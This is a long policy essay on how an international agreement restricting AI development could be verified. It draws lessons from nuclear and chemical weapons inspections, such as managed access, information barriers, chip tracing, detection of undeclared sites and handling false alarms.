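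In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three, partly because of a misunderstanding. His diplomats thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. The two conversations were informal and had no interpreter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By April 1963 the United States and Britain had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

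Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, tried to answer the fear of spying. He would accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site, as long as inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. He admitted that a suspicious tremor might come from the site of a secret defence installation and called this a real problem, but said only that the two sides would find some arrangement.

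On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. When Harriman, the American envoy, assured him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Three weeks later the three countries signed a treaty that required no inspectors. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground.

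Secrecy was probably only part of the reason. In January Khrushchev had written that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering a few only to get an agreement. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with China, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the July talks. At the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to admit Western inspectors to railway junctions, airfields and ports as a precaution against surprise attack, though not to missile bases. He could choose those places in advance, whereas under the American plan a tremor anywhere in the country might have brought inspectors to the spot. The operator of a licensed AI laboratory doesn't face that difficulty, because it knows which building inspectors will visit and can keep unrelated secrets out of it.

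### Covers, agreed routes and random rooms

Later treaties deal with secrets through managed access, which is inspection under agreed restrictions that protect information unrelated to compliance. The most detailed rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which covers short-notice inspections that one state demands because it suspects another of a violation. The inspected state must allow as much access as it can. It may protect national security and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not use this right to hide a violation.

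A state that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This duty keeps states from using managed access merely as an excuse to withhold access.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol also lets a state ask for managed access for safety, to protect commercial secrets, or to stop the spread of information that would help someone make a bomb. One example in the IAEA's guidance is a route that keeps inspectors away from dangerous parts of a building but still lets them understand what the building is for. Under the older safeguards agreements, the agency can treat a commercially sensitive step in a process as a separate accounting area, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out.

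Some of these measures would suit an AI laboratory much better than others.

| Measure | In chemical or nuclear inspections | At a licensed AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Covering equipment | Hides a sensitive device | Works for a rack if inspectors can still check its cables and serial numbers |
| Logging off computers | Hides data unrelated to the inspection | Removes most of the evidence |
| Agreed routes | Keep inspectors out of certain areas | Work for buildings but not for files |
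| Limited analysis | A sample test reports only whether listed chemicals are present | A program reports only whether a log contains an unlisted tool |
| Random selection | Inspectors choose some of the buildings or rooms | Inspectors choose some of the rooms, jobs or files |
| Records kept on site | The IAEA examines sensitive design documents in the country and leaves them there under seal | Code and data stay in a sealed room at the laboratory |

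The operator of a chemical plant can switch off its screens during an inspection because inspectors can still examine the pipes and take samples. At an AI laboratory, the computers hold both the secrets and the proof of compliance. For every file it withholds, the laboratory's operator should therefore have to offer another way to check compliance, such as a test inspectors can run on the file without reading it.

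The idea of protecting secrets by inspecting only part of a country predates these treaties. In July 1962 the American ambassador in Moscow urged Khrushchev to consider inspection by zones, calling it a serious effort to address the Soviet preoccupation with secrecy. Khrushchev kept bringing up the U-2, the American spy plane, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their conversations.

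Suppose a laboratory has 40 rooms and inspectors may enter ten chosen at random. They have a 25% chance of finding prohibited work hidden in one room, and a 70% chance if it has spread to four. If the rooms are chosen afresh every month, inspectors have an 82% chance of entering any particular room within six months. That helps them find prohibited work that stays in one place. But they would also have seen about 82% of the rooms that hold legitimate secrets, so random selection mostly delays the exposure of secrets rather than preventing it.

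Both treaties therefore restrict what inspectors may do with the information they collect. Chemical inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The chemical treaty's annex on confidentiality has the same legal force as its main text, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The IAEA may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, though it may give specific facts to its board and to staff who need them.

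### A green light instead of a measurement

Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect because the measurement itself is secret. The radiation from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but the full spectrum would also reveal details of the design. An information barrier solves this by putting the detector and its computer in a sealed box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, turns on a green or red light, and erases the data.

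The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices of this kind between 1996 and 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. For plutonium, the box could check three things:

1. whether the container holds plutonium at all;
2. whether it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, as weapons material does;
3. whether the mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

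The project ended before inspectors used such a box on any weapons material. Its engineers had to convince the warhead's owner that the box wouldn't leak the measurement, and convince the inspectors that nobody had wired the green light to come on regardless of the result. One partial solution is to build several identical boxes and let inspectors choose at random which one to use and which one to take apart.

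Inspectors can work out a secret quantity from a series of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a warhead contains between 0 and 8 kg of plutonium. If inspectors could choose a new limit for each question, they would first ask whether the mass was above 4 kg, then above 2 or 6 kg depending on the first answer, and so on. Ten answers would give them the mass to within about 8 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the limits beforehand and restrict how often inspectors can ask.

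Inspectors could use a barrier at an AI laboratory to check whether a run stayed below 10²³ FLOP, or whether a checkpoint scored below the limit on the agreed test. Replay clusters and zero-knowledge proofs are two ways to do this. But a barrier works only for questions that somebody has turned into a test, so it can't show inspectors the purpose of an experiment. To learn that, they have to see the work and talk to the people doing it.

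### How spying damaged the inspections in Iraq

Access of this kind depends on trust that inspectors aren't working for an intelligence service. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the job of eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It relied on governments to lend it experts and supply intelligence.

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. The US government confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages, but said that UNSCOM had asked for this help and that UN resolutions called for it. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, American officials gave UNSCOM the intercepted information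 that concerned its work and kept the rest. They argued that Iraq was to blame, because the same organisations guarded both its illegal weapons and its leaders. If so, anyone who listened in on efforts to hide the weapons would also have learned how to attack the government.

The Washington Post reported a worse case in March. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. According to the newspaper, they also hid antennas in the equipment to pick up Iraqi military communications. This had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task, and its current and former heads said they had not known about it. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the White House and the State Department would not comment directly.

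Iraq had already stopped the inspections in 1998, but these reports severely damaged UNSCOM's credibility and strengthened the case for abolishing it, which Russia had been demanding. The UN Security Council replaced it in December 1999. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, worried that the charges could also make it harder to verify future arms control agreements.

A UN panel that reviewed the inspections in March 1999 wanted monitoring to be "if anything, more intrusive", but with UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan. That advice poses a problem for the MIRI draft, because its American and Chinese inspectors would have the strongest reason to spy on an operator. An inspectorate could let them observe and vote while its own permanent staff install the equipment and handle the records. The operator should also be able to examine every device before it enters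 the building, and to take apart a randomly chosen duplicate.

### What an AI laboratory could lose

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says verification should protect companies' intellectual property, state secrets and the personal data in AI datasets. Operators would worry most about model weights, training methods, users' data and military work. These secrets differ enormously in size, which matters because one way to protect them is to limit how much data can leave the building.

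Suppose the only line out of the laboratory carries one kilobit (1,000 bits) per second. The table shows how long it would take to send an uncompressed example of each secret.

| Secret | Example | Size in bits | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), at 8 bits each | 8 × 10¹² | About 250 years |
| Weights | The 70-billion-weight model in the deception experiment, at 16 bits each | 1.1 × 10¹² | About 35 years |
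| User data | 100,000 characters of one person's conversations | 800,000 | 13 minutes |
| Training method | Two pages of text | 40,000 | 40 seconds |
| Military work | Whether a certain project exists | 1 | A thousandth of a second |

A slow line would therefore protect the weights very well, as long as nobody could carry out a disk. It would hardly inconvenience inspectors, who could send a ten-page report in less than three and a half minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it promising to keep weights inside a data centre with strong security and then monitor the centre closely. A licence would require such security anyway, so the operator and the inspectorate would both want it.

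Limiting the line's speed leaves one gap, because a rival can imitate a model without copying its weights. If each token takes 16 bits, a line running at one kilobit a second could carry about 160 million tokens of the model's answers in 30 days. Another laboratory could train its own model on those answers and reproduce some of the original's abilities. The inspectorate should therefore control what the line carries as well as its speed.

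A limit on data cannot protect a training method that fits on two pages, since an inspector could remember it. A leak would do more than commercial harm, because a better method would help anyone planning a secret training run, much as a centrifuge design would help someone enrich uranium. An inspectorate would therefore have its own reason to let very few people see such methods. If the operator uses only code from an approved list, inspectors can confirm this without learning anything new. But when a laboratory invents a method, somebody has to read it to decide whether the licence allows it.

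User data and military work are easier to deal with, because a licensed laboratory doesn't need either. It has no customers, and its licence could forbid military projects on the same site. Kennedy's problem of the suspicious tremor at a secret base would then rarely arise. Armed forces that want to use the laboratory's results would have to do so elsewhere, under other rules.

### Should privacy tools come first?

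Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that verifying AI agreements will be harder than verifying arms control has been unless states first develop inspection methods that protect privacy. He thinks such methods would reduce the fear of losing secrets to a level that states have accepted before. Almost all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They also accepted inspectors and equipment near sensitive objects.

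Baker also wants states to build a first, incomplete system without waiting for a full set of tools, then strengthen it quickly when the political will exists, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. He mainly considers rules on large training runs, which mechanisms on the chips would help to verify. His argument applies better to such rules than to a licensed laboratory, where inspectors would still have to judge what an experiment was for, even if a tool could count its computation privately.

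Choussat and Khoja, who propose whole-lab inspection, reply that states can already steal most of the secrets that inspectors would see. If that is right, inspection would expose few secrets that were otherwise safe. The dispute is about how much inspection would add to the existing risk of theft. Suppose a rival government has an 80% chance of stealing a method within a year. Showing the method to that government's inspectors raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, to 100%. If the chance of theft is only 20%, inspection adds 80 points. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, because intelligence services keep quiet about their successes and companies may not notice thefts.

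There are also reasons to think that inspection would reveal much more than spying does. Stolen files are often incomplete or out of date, whereas an inspector can ask the researcher who wrote the code what it does. The country with the better AI would lose more from equal access, so it has less reason to agree. If spies could see everything that inspectors would, the two governments would have less need for inspectors, although stolen evidence is awkward to show in public.

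Choussat and Khoja's case is stronger for a few licensed laboratories than for whole companies. The operator of a licensed laboratory can move unrelated secrets out before inspectors arrive, and it can reasonably accept some loss of privacy in return for permission to do otherwise prohibited research. Inspectors could read the plans, code and logs on site from the first day, while the weights stay behind a barrier. Waiting for better tools would make more sense for commercial data centres, which handle millions of people's data and can't send their customers away.

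### Better analysis can help inspectors and spies

In August 2026, Daley argued that better analysis improves both detection and espionage. If so, AI tools would make inspections more effective without making them easier to accept.

The test-ban talks are a useful check on this claim because the science of detecting explosions improved quickly after they failed. According to a once-secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), an American government paper noted in July 1965 that three inspections a year would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. Khrushchev had never offered more than three. Better analysis had therefore reduced both the access inspectors needed and their opportunities to spy.

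The same history also partly supports Daley. Better American intelligence-gathering had further improved the detection of tests, so detection and espionage had improved together outside the inspections. The smaller number of inspections also did not lead to a treaty. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would have a reason to request one after a test too small to detect. The Soviet Union had already rejected technical talks in April 1965, saying that the obstacles were political.

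Earthquake sensors record little except tremors, so better analysis of their data mostly reveals more about explosions. Data from inside an AI laboratory can reveal much more. Software can already distinguish training from inference by the electric current a chip draws, and better software might also estimate the model's size or design. An AI system that searches researchers' messages for violations will also find their best ideas. Daley's claim is convincing wherever inspectors take away raw recordings or read whole files.

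The argument that better detection enables more espionage is less convincing when the analysis stays behind an information barrier. A better program behind the barrier makes the pass-or-fail result more reliable, but inspectors still see only that result, as long as the questions are fixed and the barrier is secure.

Raw recordings also reveal more as analysis tools improve. Software written in 2030 might extract a training method from a trace of a chip's current that reveals nothing important in 2026. Deleting recordings once inspectors have settled the question they were collected for would be safest, but then nobody could reopen an old case with better tools. The inspectorate could instead leave the recordings at the laboratory under a joint seal, as the IAEA does with sensitive drawings, and require both sides to be present when anyone opens it.

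## Finding laboratories that were never declared

A government that wants to break the agreement can do so at a secret site instead of a licensed laboratory. Suppose a prohibited training run has a 95% chance of detection at a licensed laboratory and a 20% chance at a secret site. The government will choose the secret site, and raising the chance of detection at the laboratory to 99% won't change that choice. Strict inspection of licensed laboratories still helps, because the government then needs separate chips, power and staff for the secret site. These all leave traces that can reveal the site, provided someone looks for them.

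### Iraq passed its inspections

In 1969 Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the reactor fuel, and always found it there. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings at the centre that the inspectors did not routinely enter.

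The IAEA discovered the extent of Iraq's undeclared nuclear work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. A defector described the enrichment programme, and American satellite photographs showed equipment being moved. In late June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in early July.

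The inspectors' accounts of Iraq's declared uranium were correct, but the enrichment programme relied mainly on uranium that Iraq had not declared. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it counted every chip and replayed every job in a licensed hall but missed an undeclared team working next door.

The Additional Protocol of 1997 was largely a response to Iraq. States that accept it must report much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the purpose of every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site to check for undeclared work. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough if they are already there for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state never listed.

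The equivalent for AI would be to require reports on chip factories, server sales, data centres under construction and research groups that own no chips, and to give inspectors access to every building on a licensed site. With two hours' notice, an operator could stop a job but would hardly have time to remove the racks, cooling and power cables.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, is in force in more than 140 states. But it is voluntary. Iran began applying it in January 2016 without ratifying it, and stopped in February 2021. An AI agreement could require a state to accept this wider access before receiving any laboratory licence.

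### Syria's missing declarations

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified their destruction. In April 2017, however, sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun.

An OPCW team began checking Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014. Over the next decade it raised 26 issues with the Syrian government and resolved seven. Some of the issues concerned traces of chemical agents at places where Syria had declared no such work. The OPCW repeatedly reported that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete.

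Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The head of the OPCW visited Damascus two months later, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. From March 2025, OPCW teams visited declared and undeclared sites, interviewed people who had worked in the chemical weapons programme, and collected documents and samples. The organisation had information about more than 100 other places that might have been involved. Checking them is slow, partly because the war damaged sites and scattered records.

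The OPCW's checks showed that the declaration was wrong, but inspectors could not establish what was missing until the government changed. An inspectorate can't plan for that, but it could still refuse to certify a declaration it doubts, as the OPCW did, even after the state has destroyed everything it declared.

Russia's case was harder to predict. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons Russia had declared, about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, but Russia denied responsibility and has never declared a Novichok programme.

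### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No member has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997.

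The main reason is probably that a demand is also a public accusation. The accuser has to give its grounds, which may expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. Inspectors could easily find nothing, since the accused state may have up to 120 hours between the first notice and having to let them inside. It can then present the result as proof of innocence. The council can also make the accuser pay for an inspection it considers abusive, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return.

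Governments have also had gentler options than a challenge inspection, such as asking each other for clarification in private. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited OPCW experts in to identify the poison, and in Syria the OPCW relied on fact-finding missions and visits that the government had agreed to. The longer governments go without a challenge inspection, the more extreme the first one will seem.

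The threat of a challenge inspection might still deter some violations, but it evidently didn't deter Syria. A better model for AI may be the INF Treaty, which gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections at listed sites, starting at 20. Neither side had to allege a violation to use them.

An AI agreement could extend such a quota to any building with enough electricity for a large computing hall. If a country had 400 such buildings and inspectors visited 20 at random each year, each building would have a 5% chance of a visit in one year and a 23% chance over five years. Those chances are rather low, but a government with a tip about a building could use one of its visits there without revealing the tip.

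### Following the chips

For AI, the search can start at the factories. About 90% of the most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC of Taiwan, according to the UN. Inspectors could therefore draw up a balance for a whole country or the whole world:

Unlocated chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips confirmed as scrapped

The number of chips produced would be the easiest of these figures to obtain. The chips then pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies, and the records get worse at each step.

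American export controls offer a partial test of this kind of tracing, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records. Without entering a data centre, Kondi identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users and mapped the ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer.

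The research group Epoch AI gives an example that is closer to what inspectors would do. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Inspectors who found such a gap could ask the company to account for the difference, though the gap alone wouldn't show where the chips went. In a separate case, American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

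Epoch AI uses such cases in simulations to estimate the total compute smuggled into China. Because the evidence comes from indictments and investigative reporting, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about smugglers who haven't been caught.

Even the legal market is hard to map from outside. Epoch AI publishes estimates of who owns the world's AI chips, but doesn't fully break down the owners it groups as "Other". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats the country's total as an open question and estimates it in two ways. It counts the chips China could have obtained by every route, and it works out how many China would need to train and run its known models. Inspectors could use the same two estimates. If a country's models need far more compute than its declared chips can supply, some chips are probably missing from the declaration.

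An inspectorate with legal access to sales records should do better than these outsiders, but it would still have to work with years of past sales that nobody tracked for this purpose.

### Buildings, electricity and people

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre while it is still under construction, along with its cooling equipment and electrical substation. They can't show what the computers do, so they are mainly useful for choosing places to visit. Electricity records also help inspectors choose. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and cooling is included, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

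A smaller site is much harder to notice. A thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. They would need only 1.4 megawatts, an ordinary load for a factory or a hospital. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the site could be even smaller.

Intelligence services sometimes find a site without knowing how its chips got there. Fortune (2026) describes a report that the US government believed the Chinese company DeepSeek had a data centre full of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, but was unsure exactly how DeepSeek had obtained them. The government also believed DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Blackwells. If so, it located the chips too late to prevent the training.

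The finished model can be evidence too. In November 2026 researchers reported finding traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces could help inspectors check a model that someone has released or that a laboratory has handed over, but not a secret model that never leaves the building where it was trained.

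People can reveal a small site that satellites miss. The defector in Iraq did so, and whistleblowers at AI companies might too. Builders, electricians and suppliers may also know that a site exists, even if nobody has told them what it is for.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that combining several detection methods makes it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Distributed training means training one model on chips at many separate sites. MIRI has a stake in this conclusion because it wants governments to adopt its treaty, but its reasoning for combining methods is sound. If four independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a site within a year, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded.

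The methods aren't really independent, though, because a site too small to stand out in satellite images also uses less power, buys fewer chips and employs fewer people. The 76% is almost certainly too high for a site with 100 chips and might be too low for one with 100,000.

### How much compute could stay hidden?

The most detailed estimates come from Plan A, the proposal for a joint American and Chinese regime. They are often quoted as if they were a single figure, but there are three:

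- **98.5% of existing chips traced.** This figure appears in Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan. Most chips are in giant data centres, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. The other 1.5% might stay hidden.
- **No more than about 1% hidden.** This is what each government believes about the other at the end of the first year in the plan's main scenario.
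- **Between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute diverted.** This is the 80% confidence range in the plan's supplement on covert projects, and members of the team put the middle estimate at about 0.5%.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the scenario arrives at its figure. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one H100) declare them first. Within a year, the two governments account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of sales still can't be traced to a final location. Half of that turns up in data centres found through satellite images, and the governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest. These steps are plausible, but the scenario is fictional and nobody has tried them.

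The supplement's range is a forecast that assumes the United States carries out the plan competently and China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. It covers what China could acquire by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Later detection could reduce the hidden amount, and a longer period of preparation could increase it. The often-quoted 0.1% is the optimistic end of the range, and the 98.5% is close to the pessimistic end.

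The supplement's range is a share of the world's compute, but Astral Codex Ten writes at one point that 98.5% of China's chips would be open to American audits. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own chips.

Even the optimistic hidden share of 0.001% is large, at 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 280 million in the scenario's world. The table shows what the hidden chips could do if they all worked on one training run at 40% of peak speed. They would be slower if scattered over many sites.

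| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 280,000 | 2.5 hours | 10 days |
| 0.5% | 1.4 million | 30 minutes | 2 days |
| 1.4% | 3.9 million | 11 minutes | 18 hours |

Plan A can tolerate this because legal AI development continues with hundreds of times as much compute. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. However, one member of the team estimates a roughly 20% risk that, within the first ten years, a covert project overtakes legal development or is on course to.

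A ban with a few licensed laboratories would have less room for error, because legal development would mostly stand still while a hidden project caught up. The MIRI draft's limit is also absolute, and the 80 H100s that could reach it in a year are about 0.00003% of 280 million. No method of tracing chips is nearly that accurate. Inspectors could realistically hope to find a hidden project big enough to compete with today's leading companies, but they couldn't promise to find every violation of the limit.

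### Better algorithms make hidden sites smaller

These estimates also become less reassuring as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in required compute. At that rate, work that 80 H100s can do in a year today would need 27 next year, nine the year after and three the year after that. Even if inspectors traced the same share of chips each year, the untraced ones would become more dangerous.

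At the same rate, within about a year and a half, 16 H100s, the largest group the MIRI draft leaves unregulated, would be enough to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run. The inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually be searching for computers that ordinary universities and small companies own. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about Plan A. Once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, governments that don't trust each other can no longer make a reliable deal, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

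The threefold rate comes from a period when thousands of researchers were free to look for better methods, and a ban on that research should slow improvement. If the yearly improvement fell to 1.5-fold, getting from 80 chips to 3 chips would take about eight years instead of three. Inspectors would have considerably more time, but only if the ban worked, and such research is hard to detect.

Plan A would make progress mainly through more compute and hold back new algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. It would also make almost all AI research public, which helps covert projects. One team member roughly estimates that a covert project could use about 38% of overall progress under that policy, but only 7% if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation with almost no communication to the outside.

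A licensed laboratory could keep its training methods inside. This would protect the operator's secrets and also slow the rate at which hidden sites become harder to find. However, outside researchers could not check the laboratory's work, so the inspectorate would need enough experts of its own to do so.

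## From an anomaly to a finding, and what happens when access is refused

Inspectors usually find a mismatch, such as a replay that differs from the log or 40 minutes of unexplained power use, rather than a violation in progress. Somebody then has to decide what the mismatch means. Under both the nuclear and the chemical treaties, inspectors collect the evidence, but governments decide whether a state has broken the rules. Their decision can take years, while a prohibited training run may take weeks or days.

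### Who decides, and how long it takes

IAEA inspectors who find a discrepancy first ask the state to explain it. If the explanation doesn't satisfy them, they can ask for records, samples or access to more places. The agency reports concerns it can't resolve this way to its board, according to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute. Under the agency's statute, the formal route goes from the inspectors to the director general and then to the board, which makes the finding (*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*). The OPCW's process has similar stages, but different bodies make the decisions.

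| Stage | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| First questions | Inspectors and the director general ask the state | Staff ask the state to correct its declaration; members can also question each other |
| Access beyond routine visits | The director general requests a special inspection; the board can declare it urgent | Any member can demand a challenge inspection; three quarters of the executive council can stop it |
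| Finding | The board, with 35 member states | The executive council, with 41 member states, or the conference of all members |
| Referral | The board reports to the UN Security Council | The council or the conference reports to the UN |
| Penalty | The board can cut off technical aid; the Security Council can impose sanctions | The conference can suspend a member's rights; the Security Council can impose sanctions |

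The IAEA's board took less than a year from the first inspections in North Korea to a finding of non-compliance in April 1993. With Iran, the board took about six years from the first suspicious samples to a finding, and another 15 months to a referral. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the chemical attacks that led to the penalty.

*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reports that none of the IAEA's non-compliance cases up to 2015 followed the simple path in the statute, and that all of them caused political controversy. In 2003 the agency's staff stopped considering themselves bound to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay approves, because this leaves the verdict to the board and protects the staff's reputation for neutrality. He also warns against making the process automatic, since no definition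 will settle the ambiguous cases. An AI inspectorate could likewise have its staff report and its board give the verdict, but it would have much less time for diplomacy.

### Why most alarms will be false

If a replay of one training segment gives a different result from the log, the operator may have logged work that never took place. A software bug could also cause the mismatch, as could a chip that miscalculated without any warning. Meta recorded six such miscalculations in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. At that rate, a laboratory with 10,000 chips would have about two a month.

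Inspectors can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by repeating the calculation under different conditions. If a chip in the replay cluster was at fault, a second replay on other chips will match the log. A software bug should also affect test jobs that the inspectors wrote themselves. The hardest case is a fault in one of the operator's own chips during the original run, because every replay will then differ from the log, as it would after a breach. The suspect chip may repeat the error when tested, but many such faults are intermittent. An operator could also blame a chip that it has thrown away, so the licence should require it to keep failed chips under seal.

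The number of checks makes this harder. Suppose inspectors run 2,000 automatic checks a day, and one record in a thousand fails even though the operator has complied. That produces about two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. Suppose the operator also cheats once a year in a way that affects a single checked record, and the check has a 90% chance of catching it. Only about one alarm in 812 will be real. An official who dismissed every alarm would be right almost 99.9% of the time but miss every violation.

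A second check helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first check's. Only one honest record in a million would fail both, or 0.73 a year, while a real violation would fail both 81% of the time. Slightly more than half of the remaining alarms would be real. But if both checks use software with the same bug, the second will repeat the first one's mistake. This is a good reason for replay clusters to have different hardware and software, as in Cankaya's design. Large violations are also easier to recognise, because thirty failures from one job in a night would be very hard to explain by chance.

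### When cheating pays

An investigation deters an operator only if being caught costs it something. Game theorists have studied this since the 1960s in models called inspection games. In the simplest one, G is what the operator gains from cheating without being caught, C is what it loses if caught, and p is the chance of detection. Its expected gain from cheating is:

(1 − p) × G − p × C

This is below zero, so that cheating doesn't pay, when:

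p > G / (G + C)

The table uses arbitrary units, since only the ratio between G and C matters.

| Situation | G | C | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest commercial advantage | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| The same, but vetoes block nine penalties in ten | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| A large strategic advantage | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| A decisive lead in AI | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |

A weak penalty can therefore reduce deterrence as much as a tenfold increase in the gain. A decisive AI lead could both raise the gain and weaken the penalty, because a government that expected lasting dominance from superintelligence might also expect to be able to ignore sanctions. If C falls to zero, any chance of detection below 100% is too low to deter a violation.

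The formula also assumes that an operator who is caught gains nothing. If inspectors detect the violation only after the model is finished and copied, the operator suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. The expected penalty then outweighs the gain only when p is greater than G/C. That threshold is 25% for the modest advantage, not much higher than before, but 250% for the large strategic advantage, which is impossible. Detection has to come early enough to stop the run, and someone has to act on it. If inspectors detect 90% of violations in time but officials act on only half of those, the p in the formula is 45%.

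### Iran after the 2015 agreement

Iran has been through the formal stages twice. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council over undeclared nuclear work, and the Council imposed a series of sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions in return for much closer monitoring and limits on enrichment, which were meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges, so the IAEA also put cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts to track how many Iran made. This was similar to counting AI chips at the factory.

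The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) describes the compromise that followed. The cameras kept running and technicians serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. The IAEA hoped to use them to fill in the record if Iran returned to the deal. An incident at one workshop in June 2021 damaged some equipment and destroyed data, and the replacement cameras did not arrive until December.

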